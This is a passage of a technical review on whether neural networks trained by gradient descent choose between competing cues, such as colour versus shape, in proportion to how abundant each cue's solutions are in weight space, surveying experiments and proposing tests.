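The agreement depends on the data and on how training works. The table shows how much of each sample consists of functions found in both samples.

| Comparison on MNIST | Share of trained networks | Share of random solutions |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, correct labels | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| SGD, 20% of training labels random | 24.3% | 99.3% |
| Idealised training with extremely small steps | 100% | 77.5% |

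With 20% random labels, training still found nearly all the common functions, but most runs ended with functions that random sampling never produced. The trained networks misclassified 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.8% for random solutions. The last row uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a theory of gradient descent with infinitely small steps in infinitely wide networks. Even in this idealised case, training missed functions that made up more than a fifth of the random solutions.

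Mingard and colleagues attribute the agreement to the enormous differences in volume between functions. A function with a much larger volume should usually have a larger basin of attraction too, even if training also favours some functions for other reasons. Suppose those other reasons can change the odds between two functions by a factor of 1,000. If one function has $10^{20}$ times the volume of the other, training will still find it almost every time, but if it has only ten times the volume, training may favour the other. Random labels reduce the differences in volume, which fits the weaker agreement in that experiment. The argument applies to colour and shape only if their abundances differ by a very large factor, and nobody has measured the ratio.

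Training settings have smaller effects. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy, average test error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the step size with batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. With squared error as the loss, larger batches generalised better instead. None of these choices changes which weights fit the training set or how much volume they fill. So if two batch sizes produce functions in different proportions, at least one set of proportions must differ from that among random solutions.

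In one test, agreement was about the same with Adagrad, another variant of gradient descent, whether training stopped at the first perfect fit or continued for 64 more passes through the data. But the test images were ordinary digits, and further training could change a network's answers to conflict examples without changing its answers to those digits.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to cues

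Every cue predicts the label in the diagonal dataset, so a network that uses colour and one that uses shape give the same answers on every diagonal test image. They therefore compute the same function by the definition that Mingard and colleagues used. Suppose half of all random solutions use colour and half use shape, but every training run ends with colour. $P_B$ and $P_{SGD}$ would still agree perfectly on diagonal test images.

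The 913 functions also provide fewer than 913 independent comparisons. Mingard and colleagues found that networks' mistakes on different test images were almost independent, so they could estimate the probability of a set of mistakes by multiplying their individual probabilities. If only ten images were hard enough to cause mistakes, there would be 1,024 possible combinations of right and wrong answers. Trained and random networks with the same ten error rates would then produce each combination with about the same probability. The match in error rates is still striking, but it is between tens of numbers, not hundreds.

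Answers to conflict examples would not be independent. A network that gives the colour answer for a red square will usually give it for a green ellipse too, so we can't use agreement about individual hard digits to infer how often a network answers all the conflict examples by colour.

Predicting which cue a network prefers also requires more accuracy. A factor of ten is tiny on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it could determine the preferred cue. If half of all random solutions used colour and half used shape, and training multiplied the odds in favour of colour by nine, 90% of runs would end with colour.

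We could easily change the experiment to test cues. The 100 test images could all be conflict examples, and we would count how many networks in each sample follow each cue instead of comparing exact lists of answers. For a wide network, we could then use the Gaussian process to estimate abundance without searching for solutions.

### The strong and basin forms of the volume hypothesis

Under the strong form of the volume hypothesis, training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose show why this form fails near a minimum, using a loss that curves upwards by different amounts in different directions.

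With two weights, such a loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h_1\theta_1^2 + h_2\theta_2^2\right)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the curvatures. Gradient descent with very small steps shrinks each weight exponentially, so that after time $t$

$$\theta_i(t) = \theta_i(0)\,e^{-h_i t}$$

Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 4 and the starting weights come from a standard Gaussian. The outcomes are spread about 20 times as widely along the flat direction as along the steep one after one unit of time, and about 400 times as widely after two. In the Bayesian posterior, this ratio never exceeds 2, however much data there is. Gradient descent therefore leaves the outcomes in a much thinner strip than Bayesian sampling would.

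Adding random noise of equal strength in every direction would correct this, given enough time. The noise from small batches is usually stronger in steep directions, so it doesn't produce the Bayesian distribution either.

The basin form concerns only the total probability of each separate low-loss region, so the squeezing near a minimum doesn't contradict it. If one region has three times the reference probability of another, training should end there three times as often. The claim would be true by definition if it were about basins of attraction instead of low-loss regions.

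Even if the basin form is true, it may not predict which cue a network prefers. In the two-weight example, solutions for both cues lie in one connected low-loss region, so training can change each cue's share by reaching some parts of that region more often than others. The basin form predicts preference only if the solutions within each region all use the same cue.

Scherlis and Belrose also give a formula that works for any two groups of solutions, connected or not. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the shares of training runs that end with cues 1 and 2, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the cues' abundances. Then

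$$\log\frac{Q_1}{Q_2} = \log\frac{A_1}{A_2} + \log\frac{D_1}{D_2}$$

where $D_k$ is how often training ends among cue $k$'s solutions per unit of reference probability. Suppose colour has an abundance of 60% and shape 5%, while 97 of 100 runs end with colour and one with shape. The odds are 12 to 1 among random solutions and 97 to 1 after training. In natural logarithms, 4.57 is the sum of 2.48 from abundance and 2.09 from training.

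Under the strong form, the last term is zero for solutions with equal loss. A weaker form requires only that the abundance term be larger, as it is in this example. The formula lets us report how far training departs from proportionality, not only whether it does. Because it is an accounting identity, it doesn't prove that abundance causes any part of the preference.

### Networks that use only the simplest cue

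Several studies of competing cues explain preference by how the weights change during training. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which the exact complexity of each cue was known. A simple cue is a number that is high for positive examples and low for negative ones, so one threshold separates the classes. For a more complex cue, the classes alternate in five or seven bands along the number line, so separating them takes four or six thresholds.

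One dataset had 50 cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One cue was simple, with a single threshold, and the other 49 were complex, with five bands. To find out which cues a network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label but leaves a realistic value in every example. The network did no better than chance when they shuffled the simple cue, but its answers and confidence barely changed when they shuffled all the complex cues at once.

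Three kinds of network behaved this way, and one still did not use the complex cues when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn these cues well once the simple cue was removed. In another test, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four large convolutional networks used only the digit, although one reached 95.4% accuracy with only the photographs.

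Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and two predictive cues, one simple and one with three bands. Near the start of training, the simple cue pushes a unit's weight in a consistent direction. On the banded cue, one class lies at 0 and the other at −1 and +1, so the pushes from the two outer bands nearly cancel. After a few steps, the network makes very few errors, but the weights on the banded cue have barely changed. The result holds even if the classes are much closer together on the simple cue.

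In the two-weight example, long training leads to the maximum-margin classifier. Here, a large-margin classifier would use both cues, so training doesn't always reach one in the time it has.

These experiments measured preference but not abundance. Solutions that use only the simple cue may also be the most abundant, in which case the results of training would match abundance. The 249 complex cues don't rule this out, because there are many ways to use them but each way may fill only a tiny volume.

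Another experiment by Shah and colleagues would be especially worth repeating with a measure of abundance. They made the simple cue 95% accurate and kept the complex cues perfect. The networks still relied on the simple cue and got about 5% of test examples wrong. They fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions to the simple cue. It is hard to guess whether more solutions follow the simple cue and memorise its exceptions or follow a complex cue that has none.

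Most of this evidence comes from artificial data, because cues are hard to define exactly in natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make this point about earlier work, including that of Shah and colleagues, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They formally define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that such networks have it.

### A linear cue against XOR

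In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed the competition between two cues through a whole training run. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the *exclusive or*, or XOR, and neither number alone gives information about the label. The third number, $x_3$, equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

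XOR is a more valid cue than $x_3$, because XOR is always right and $x_3$ is wrong in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. The two become nearly equally valid as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The theorem covers this case because it requires $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer.

The network has one hidden layer and learns by SGD, with new examples at every step. Without $x_3$, such a network learns XOR from a number of examples only slightly larger than $d$, up to logarithmic factors. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that with $x_3$ present, a network trained on the same amount of data follows $x_3$ almost every time. Its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cues agree and 0% on those where they conflict.

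The proof divides training into stages. In a very short first stage, the weights on $x_3$ take the signs that help predict the label. They then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR grow at a similar percentage rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 inputs, this gives $x_3$ a roughly 100-fold head start.

In the last and longest stage, the network already labels nearly all the examples correctly and confidently. The gradients from these examples become very small, which slows the growth of the $x_3$ weights and almost stops that of the XOR weights. The network could still improve on the conflict examples, but there are too few of them to change the outcome in the available time.

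If $\lambda$ stays fixed, XOR can eventually take over. In simulations with 100 inputs, several units switched to it around step 500 when conflict examples were common enough. Other units kept using the earlier cue, $x_3$.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a simplified network with a single unit. In that model, the strength of $x_3$ settles at $\sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma = \log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$. If XOR has a small strength $s$ at that point, the number of further steps before it overtakes $x_3$ is approximately

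$$\frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma}/s)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $s = 0.001$, this is about 370 steps if 10% of examples are conflict examples, 1,700 if 1% are, and 11,400 if 0.1% are. An experimenter who always stopped at step 1,000 would report XOR in the first case and $x_3$ in the other two. Without conflict examples, the waiting time becomes infinite, so in this model longer training would not change the preferred cue.

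The proof explains the preference for $x_3$ without using the volume of either cue's solutions, and LaBonte and Muthukumar didn't measure that volume, so most solutions could also use $x_3$. But a match between preference and abundance in a similar network would not be enough to show that abundance caused the preference, because the growth of the weights already accounts for it.

### Full-batch and small-batch training

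If two training methods produce networks that rely on different cues on the same data, abundance can't explain the difference, because the possible solutions are the same for both methods. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* predicts such a difference. In its model, networks end up relying on the shortcut under full-batch gradient descent and on the *core* cue, the one that is always right, under small-batch training.

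In the model, each training example is a player in a repeated game. A player's strategy is the part of the network that its gradient mainly strengthens, which detects either the core cue or the shortcut. Its payoff is how much its own loss falls after a step. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and players occasionally switch strategies at random.

A simple game with payoffs we chose shows why batch size could matter. A core player gets 4 against another core player and 0 against a shortcut player. A shortcut player gets 3 against a core player and 2 against another shortcut player. Everyone does best if all players use the core strategy, but the shortcut strategy is safer.

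In full-batch training, each player's payoff depends on the average of the whole population. The core strategy then has the higher payoff only if more than two thirds of the players use it. If all players start with the shortcut, about two thirds must switch by chance before the core strategy can take over, while the reverse change requires only about one third to switch. In the long run, the population therefore spends nearly all its time using the shortcut.

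In small batches, two core players can land in the same batch by chance. With batches of two, each then gets 4 while the surrounding shortcut players get 2, so the core strategy begins to spread. Two shortcut players in a core population get at most 3 each, while nearly everyone else gets 4, so the shortcut doesn't spread. The population now spends nearly all its time playing the core strategy.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the two cues use separate parts of the network and that the directions in which examples push the weights have fixed relations to each other. They also divide an "effective" number of examples into batches, which only approximates real batches.

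The experimental support is also limited. It comes from red and green digits whose colour matched the label in only 90% of cases. Full-batch training and training with batches of 128 both fitted the training set perfectly, with test accuracies of 97.10% and 98.06% respectively. If colour also matched the label in 90% of the test images, a network that used only colour would have scored about 90%. Even if every mistake fell on an image whose colour conflicted with its label, the full-batch network classified at least 71% of those images by digit, and the small-batch network about 81%. Both networks therefore mainly used the digit. The gradients grouped the images by colour after full-batch training and by digit after small-batch training, which fits the theory, but this is weaker evidence than a change in the networks' answers.

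The study didn't measure abundance either. Since colour was wrong for 10% of the training images, no network that used only colour was a solution. A better test would use the diagonal dataset and compare how full-batch and small-batch networks answer conflict examples. A clear difference would rule out proportional training for at least one method, even without an estimate of abundance.

### What a decisive comparison would report

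A direct test for cues has to measure preference and abundance with the same network, diagonal dataset and distribution of starting weights, and give a margin of error for each. Suppose 700 of 1,000 random solutions use colour and 300 use shape, while 291 of 300 training runs end with colour and nine with shape. The 95% intervals are about 67% to 73% for colour's abundance and 94% to 98% for its preference. Colour leads on both measures, but training doesn't select cues in proportion to their abundance, since the odds in favour of colour are about 14 times higher after training than among random solutions.

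The most informative pairs of cues have moderately different abundances. If 99.99% of solutions used colour, nearly every method of finding a solution would find one that uses colour. A 100% preference for colour would then hardly distinguish training that selects cues in proportion to their abundance from training that strongly favours cues that are quick to learn.

The comparison should include several optimisers. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam reduce the advantage of functions with large volumes, because adjusting the step sizes makes training depend less on how the weights represent a function. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks flat regions, should increase that advantage. If they are right, the preference for an abundant cue should be weakest with Adam, stronger with SGD and strongest with sharpness-aware minimisation.

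Langevin dynamics would be a useful control because it adds noise of equal strength in every direction and, if run long enough, would sample from the Bayesian posterior. The share of its solutions that use colour should then match an estimate of abundance weighted by the same posterior. If it doesn't, either the run was too short or the estimate is wrong. Scherlis and Belrose warn that deep networks would need unrealistically long runs, so this check may work only for small networks.

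The experimenters should test each run when it first fits the training data perfectly and again at several lower losses. Each time, they should recalculate abundance for that loss and report the shares of mixed and unexplained solutions.

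## Changing the network or the data to test for cause

A simple cue may be both abundant and quick to learn, so even if networks always preferred the more abundant cue, abundance might not be the reason. To separate the two explanations, we would have to change one cause and hold the other fixed. Suppose we could make shape solutions 100 times as common without making shape quicker to learn. The preference for shape should then rise if abundance matters and stay the same if only speed matters.

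The classifier with two weights allows a change of this kind. Cutting the spread of $w_1$ lowered cue 1's abundance from 79.5% to 20.5%, yet long training still ended with cue 1 every time. Nobody appears to have made such a clean change in a deep network. Researchers have changed the activation function, the spread of the starting weights or the training data, and each of these can affect both abundance and learning speed. It is therefore easier to refute the abundance explanation with these results than to confirm it. Abundance could hardly be the cause if a large change in it did not change preference, but if both changed, learning speed could still be the reason.

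### What makes random networks simple

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues examined untrained networks with random weights. They ran each network on a regular grid of two-number inputs and displayed the outputs as a greyscale picture. The picture has a few smooth patches if the network's function is simple, and looks more like static if it is complex.

One of their measures of complexity splits the picture into waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave:

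$$C = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde{f}(k)}{\sum_k \tilde{f}(k)}$$

Here $\tilde{f}(k)$ is the strength of frequency $k$. If frequencies 1, 2 and 3 have strengths 8, 1 and 1, the complexity is 1.3. Reversing the strengths raises it to 2.7. Another measure uses polynomials of increasing order instead of waves, and a third measures how well the list of outputs compresses. All three gave similar results.

Nearly every random ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. Networks with smoother variants of ReLU, such as GELU, behaved similarly. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations computed much more complex functions when they were deeper or had larger weights.

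Larger weights affect ReLU and tanh units differently. Doubling a positive input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the function without changing its shape. A tanh unit also nearly doubles its output when its input rises from 0.1 to 0.2. But with weights 30 times larger, those inputs become 3 and 6, and the outputs are 0.995 and 1.000. The unit now works almost like a switch, and layers of such units can produce many abrupt changes.

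Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a fixed mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together raised complexity. Width made no difference, which fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width barely changed the accuracy of randomly drawn solutions.

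Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its weights directly set the strengths of the waves in its output, so random weights produced pictures like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the network was useless in practice. When they repeated Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check experiment, randomly drawn solutions generalised well with an ordinary network, even after a change of loss function, but not with this one. Whether good solutions are common or rare in a weight space therefore depends on the network's design.

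These measurements don't show how many solutions use a given cue, because they cover all random networks, nearly all of which would fail to fit a given training set. They also can't distinguish between two equally complex cues, such as the brightness of the red and green channels, even though one might have far more solutions because its signal is stronger. EleutherAI looked for the effects of depth and weight size in local volumes and didn't find them.

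### Moving a network from colour to digits

*Neural Redshift* includes one experiment with competing cues. Each image shows a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and the label is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. Two test sets each randomise one cue, either the digit or the colour, so that only the other still predicts the label.

Teney and colleagues changed the network by placing a constant $\alpha$ inside each activation function $\phi$, so that a layer computes

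$$\phi\left(\alpha(Wx + b)\right)$$

from its input $x$, weights $W$ and offsets $b$. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, a larger $\alpha$ made untrained networks more complex. It also affected what networks learned. Those with a small $\alpha$ learned colour more easily, while those with an intermediate $\alpha$ did best on the digit. Accuracy on the digit fell again when $\alpha$ was larger still, especially with sine, for which complexity also rose fastest.

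This seems to be the closest anyone has come to changing abundance and checking whether a network switches between two equally valid cues. Changing one number in the network weakened its preference for colour, so the images alone don't determine that preference. But Teney and colleagues measured average complexity, not the share of solutions that use colour. Accuracy on one cue can also fall without the network switching to the other, because a network that has memorised its training images does badly on both test sets.

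They describe the constant as a way to mimic larger weights without side effects on optimisation, but under plain gradient descent it also changes how far each training step moves the layer's effective weights, $V = \alpha W$. The gradient for $W$ is $\alpha$ times the gradient for $V$, and each change in $W$ changes $V$ by $\alpha$ times as much. A training step therefore moves $V$ by $\alpha^2$ times the usual distance, which is nine times as far when $\alpha = 3$. In the two-weight example, a similar rescaling of one weight reversed the preference without affecting abundance. Here the constant rescales every weight in the layer equally, so it needn't favour either cue, but it does change how fast this layer learns relative to any layer without the constant.

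Dividing the layer's step size by $\alpha^2$ would remove this effect, making the constant equivalent to larger starting weights. This still would not isolate abundance, because the distribution of starting weights determines both where training begins and how much each solution counts.

In the same study, Teney and colleagues also started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, in a network design that favours simple ones. Training didn't produce complex solutions. They conclude that the design is a common cause of what the network computes before and after training. They disagree with Ramasinghe and colleagues, who had earlier found that networks with high frequencies at the start also learn high frequencies better, and concluded that the starting function influences the final one. Teney and colleagues' result makes it less likely that trained networks are simple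 only because they start out simple, but it doesn't show whether the design works by making simple solutions abundant or by making them quick to reach.

### Learning an activation function for each cue

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for activation functions that suit a particular dataset. They described each function by its values at about 50 points, typically between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights while keeping the activation function fixed. After each run, an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the trained network's results on validation data.

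The test with competing cues used images that each joined a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10. In the training set, both the digit and the photograph predicted the label. In each of two test sets, only one of them did, and the other came from a random class. A fully connected network with ReLU units relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

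They learned two activation functions, one using validation images in which the digit was informative and the other using images in which the photograph was. Each function made the network rely more on the intended tile. The function learned for photographs raised accuracy on them above the ReLU network's 10%, but not to the level of a ReLU network trained on images in which only the photograph predicted the label. With enough further training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit.

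The same training images and general method can therefore lead to different cues, so gradient descent doesn't inevitably produce a preference for digits. But the outer loop selected each activation function for the behaviour of the trained network, so it would have kept a function whether it made photograph solutions more abundant, only made them quicker to learn, or slowed the learning of digits. The return to digits also means that the activation function's effect depended on when training stopped.

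Teney and colleagues do make a claim about abundance for a different task, which uses a table of data about electricity. They moved the weights of trained networks in random directions and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by their *total variation*, the sum of all the rises and falls in the output along a straight line between two training examples. Outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 have a total variation of 3, while 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 have a total variation of 1. The functions near the most accurate network were much more complex than those near the others, and Teney and colleagues infer that complex functions are more abundant in that network's weight space.

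That measurement covers small slices of weight space around single trained networks and includes weight settings that no longer fit the data, so it is better evidence about the neighbourhood of each network than about the whole solution set. Repeating it on the images with two tiles, and recording which tile each nearby solution uses, would at least link the measurement to a cue.

### Weakening the bias among Boolean functions

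*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* comes closer to a causal test, although it involves no competing cues. Mingard and colleagues (2025) used networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units to turn seven yes/no inputs into one yes/no output. Increasing $\sigma_w$, which sets the spread of the random weights, from 1 to 8 moved the networks into the chaotic regime and weakened their simplicity bias. The same change had almost no effect with ReLU units, consistent with the results in *Neural Redshift*.

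Even at $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. That sounds like an overwhelming advantage, but complex functions are far more numerous. There are roughly $2^K$ functions with a complexity of $K$ bits. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-bK}$, their combined probability is proportional to

$$2^K \times 2^{-bK} = 2^{(1-b)K}$$

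When $b = 1$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. When $b = 0.9$, functions of 100 bits are together 32 times as likely as functions of 50 bits, although each one is much less likely. The networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ were close to the balanced case, $b = 1$, and those with $\sigma_w = 8$ mostly computed complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors. They usually learned a function more complex than the target, while the networks with the stronger bias usually learned a simpler one. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

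To check whether abundance could account for these outcomes, they predicted the complexity of the trained networks from the random ones. For $m$ training examples, the prediction was

$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,(1-\epsilon_K)^m$$

where $P(K)$ is the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity $K$, and $\epsilon_K$ represents the error rate of the best functions at that complexity. The second factor estimates how likely such a function is to fit the training set. A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs, for example, fits 64 random examples with a probability of only about 3.8%.

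The predictions matched the main changes in the trained networks for both values of $\sigma_w$, for three targets and for training sets of different sizes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation within one kind of network, because changing the bias moved training outcomes in the predicted direction. The change affected only how often random weights produce each function, not which functions the network can compute.

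But $\sigma_w$ also sets the starting weights for training. A network at $\sigma_w = 8$ usually begins with a complex function and follows a different path, so the experiment can't separate the effect of abundance from the effect of the starting point. The evidence on images is less complete because those networks were too large for a full prediction. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images made more test errors as $\sigma_w$ or the number of layers increased. On MNIST, random networks with a larger $\sigma_w$ also produced more boundaries between classes.

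The Boolean system would suit an experiment on cues. One cue could be the first input, and the other could be 1 when exactly one of the second and third inputs is 1. The training set could be the 64 of the 128 inputs on which the cues agree, and the test set could be the 64 on which they conflict. One could then raise $\sigma_w$ and see whether the ratio of random networks that follow each cue changes along with the ratio of training runs that end up following each cue. If the second cue never appeared in random draws, the Gaussian-process approximation might still estimate its abundance.

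### Using training examples to remove solutions

Changing the data gives much more direct control over abundance. Each new training example keeps the solutions that label it correctly and removes the rest. If a fraction $q_k$ of the solutions that use cue $k$ survive, the new abundance is

$$A_k' = \frac{A_k\,q_k}{\sum_j A_j\,q_j}$$

where the sum covers every group of solutions, including those that mix cues. For pure colour solutions, $q_k$ is 1 after a diagonal example and 0 after a conflict example labelled by shape.

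With a looser cut-off, some colour solutions remain, as networks that follow colour almost everywhere and memorise the exception. Suppose 90% of solutions mostly follow colour and 10% mostly follow shape. If adding a conflict example leaves 1% of the first group and 95% of the second, colour's abundance drops to about 9%. More conflict examples would usually reduce it further. How quickly it falls depends on how much of the weight space contains networks that can memorise exceptions without changing their other answers, which nobody seems to have measured.

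Researchers can also add a new cue while leaving the old solutions almost untouched. In *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues chose a pixel position and a colour for each class of CIFAR-10, then set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified only 15.56% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 94.01% for one trained on the originals. The network trained on the originals labelled 99.52% of the altered images correctly, so solutions that rely on the object still fit almost all of the altered data.

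When Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on ordinary images and continued training it on the altered ones, it too came to depend on the pixel. In their plot, the loss surface was much flatter around the pixel solution. The weights had also moved less from their starting point when training accuracy first reached 90%, and they attribute the shortcut to this tendency to find a nearby solution. A flat surface is weak evidence of a large volume, and a short distance suggests that the solution was easy to reach. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

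### Predictive cues and available cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Katherine Hermann and colleagues varied a cue's availability separately from its *predictivity*, or how well it predicts the label. Each example began as two noisy numbers, one for the core cue and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time. The researchers spread each number over 100 inputs and made one cue more available by scaling up its contribution to those inputs.

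When both cues were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied on the more available cue, the shortcut, even if it was less predictive. Because the two cues were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so Hermann and colleagues subtracted the ideal classifier's reliance from the network's. The difference, which can range from −1 to 1, reached 0.53 for one network they show.

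Their theory for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units gives a simple rule. If $a_i$ is the availability of cue $i$ and $\mu_i$ is the distance of its average value from zero in each class, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product

$$a_i\,\mu_i$$

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$, and 85% to $\mu = 1.04$. The network should therefore prefer the less predictive cue once that cue is about 1.24 times as available. The derivation assumes little noise and approximates the network's behaviour, so this ratio is only a guide to real networks. In the theory, linear networks have no such bias. When the classes overlap, as they did here, a linear classifier has one best boundary, so it cannot choose between equally good cues.

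In images, availability can depend on size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, and a ResNet-18 favoured the larger object even when it was somewhat less predictive. They also trained the same kind of network to recognise birds in photographs where the background was a less reliable clue than the bird. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing its colour each improved accuracy when bird and background conflicted. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Wu and colleagues found that a single pixel was enough.

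These experiments show that availability affects preference even when predictivity stays the same, but they don't show how. In the two-weight example, amplifying a cue made its solutions more abundant and also made its weight grow faster. Amplifying a cue may have both effects here too, but Hermann and colleagues didn't estimate abundance.

One of their results is evidence against using the complexity of random networks as a stand-in for abundance. Deeper ReLU networks relied more on the shortcut, yet in *Neural Redshift* extra depth had almost no effect on the complexity of random ReLU networks. The two cues differ only in strength, so a measure of complexity is unlikely to distinguish them. Abundance itself might still have changed with depth.

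### Unreliable texture early, reliable texture later

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues test whether early experience with an unreliable cue protects a network from shortcut learning later. They laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 photograph. The texture matched the object's class with probability $p$, so at $p = 0.10$ it gave no information about the label, and at $p = 1$ it always matched.

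They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet18 at different values of $p$, then continued training them on images whose texture was highly predictive. The table gives the two networks' average responses to conflict examples.

| Early value of $p$ | Before further training | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30.5 / 6.8 | 4.7 / 82.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.25 | 24.3 / 29.0 | 1.7 / 94.1 | 0 / 100 |
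| 0.50 | 15.4 / 55.8 | 0.6 / 98.1 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.75 | 8.8 / 74.7 | 0.2 / 99.4 | 0 / 100 |
| 1.00 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

*Percentage of conflict examples answered by object / by texture.*

Before the further training, making the texture less reliable greatly reduced its use. At $p = 0.75$, a network that followed texture alone would have mislabelled a quarter of its training images, so it would not have been a solution. The networks still followed texture about three quarters of the time. They may have memorised the exceptions or stopped training before fitting them. Degrading the images did not have the same effect as making the texture less reliable. When the texture remained fully predictive in degraded images, the networks followed it on 98.1% of conflict examples.

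One epoch of training with a predictive texture removed most of the benefit, and 48 epochs removed all of it. All the networks trained on the same kind of data in this second stage, so texture solutions were equally abundant for every row of the table. The differences after one epoch must therefore come from the networks' earlier training. Their disappearance by 48 epochs fits the idea that abundance decides the outcome in the long run, but it fits equally well with texture being easier to learn.

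The test was also mild, because even the best networks had recognised only 30.5% of the objects in conflict examples and so had little accuracy to lose. Early training protected one network better on an easier task with textured digits. A small attention-based network that began at $p = 0.25$ still classified 95.4% of conflict examples by digit after fine-tuning, compared with 48.0% for one that began at $p = 1$.

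### Which studies measured abundance

Most of these experiments changed preference without measuring abundance.

| Study | What changed | Evidence about abundance | Evidence about preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teney and colleagues, 2024 | Constant inside the activation function | Complexity of random networks, whether or not they fit the data | Accuracy when only colour or only the digit is informative |
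| Teney and colleagues, 2025 | Activation function | None for the competing tiles | Accuracy when only one tile is informative |
| Mingard and colleagues, 2025 | Spread of the random weights | Probability of each level of complexity | None for cues, but the complexity of trained networks |
| Wu and colleagues, 2022 | One pixel in each training image | Flatness of the loss in a plot | Accuracy on images without the pixel |
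| Hermann and colleagues, 2023 | Availability, predictivity and depth | None | Reliance on each cue |
| *Early Cue Precision*, 2026 | Reliability of the texture | None | Answers to conflict examples |

Only Mingard and colleagues varied the bias while estimating the probabilities of random solutions and comparing them with the results of training. They grouped functions by complexity, not by cue. No study here measured the share of solutions that use each of two equally valid cues, changed that share, and counted how many training runs ended with each cue.

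### When the same bias helps and when it hurts

A bias towards simple functions seems to work well for ordinary image classification. When Teney and colleagues learned activation functions for four standard image datasets, starting from ReLU, they got smooth curves much like GELU and gained very little accuracy. But they also changed the function the networks had to learn, while keeping the same images, by asking for the class as a single number. On this task, the learned activation functions clearly helped, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

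The contrast is sharper in arithmetic. A strong simplicity bias makes the right answer hard to find when it isn't simple. On 22 tasks such as modular addition, where a small change in the input can change the answer completely, ReLU networks had an average score of 19.9%, compared with 61.5% for networks using an activation function learned on all the tasks together.

When cues compete, the same simple function can be right on one set of images and wrong on another. If colour solutions are abundant because colour is simple, their abundance would help explain both low test error where colour still predicts the label and failure where it doesn't. The volume hypothesis was proposed to explain low test error, but it doesn't limit the effect of volume to functions that people want.

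The cost of a shortcut then depends on how often the cues conflict in use. In one experiment from *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, the researchers took networks whose weights they no longer changed and trained a simple classifier on their outputs to recognise textured digits. When texture had always matched the digit in training, accuracy was 98.7% on matching images and 0.5% on conflict examples. When texture had matched only at chance level, the figures were 61.7% and 58.9%. If a fraction $r$ of the images in use are conflict examples, the two classifiers are equally accurate when

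$$98.7(1-r) + 0.5r = 61.7(1-r) + 58.9r$$

which gives $r \approx 0.39$. Someone who expects fewer than 39% conflict examples would get more correct answers from the classifier that relies on texture. The average hides where the errors fall, however, because that classifier would still mislabel nearly every image on which texture and digit disagree.
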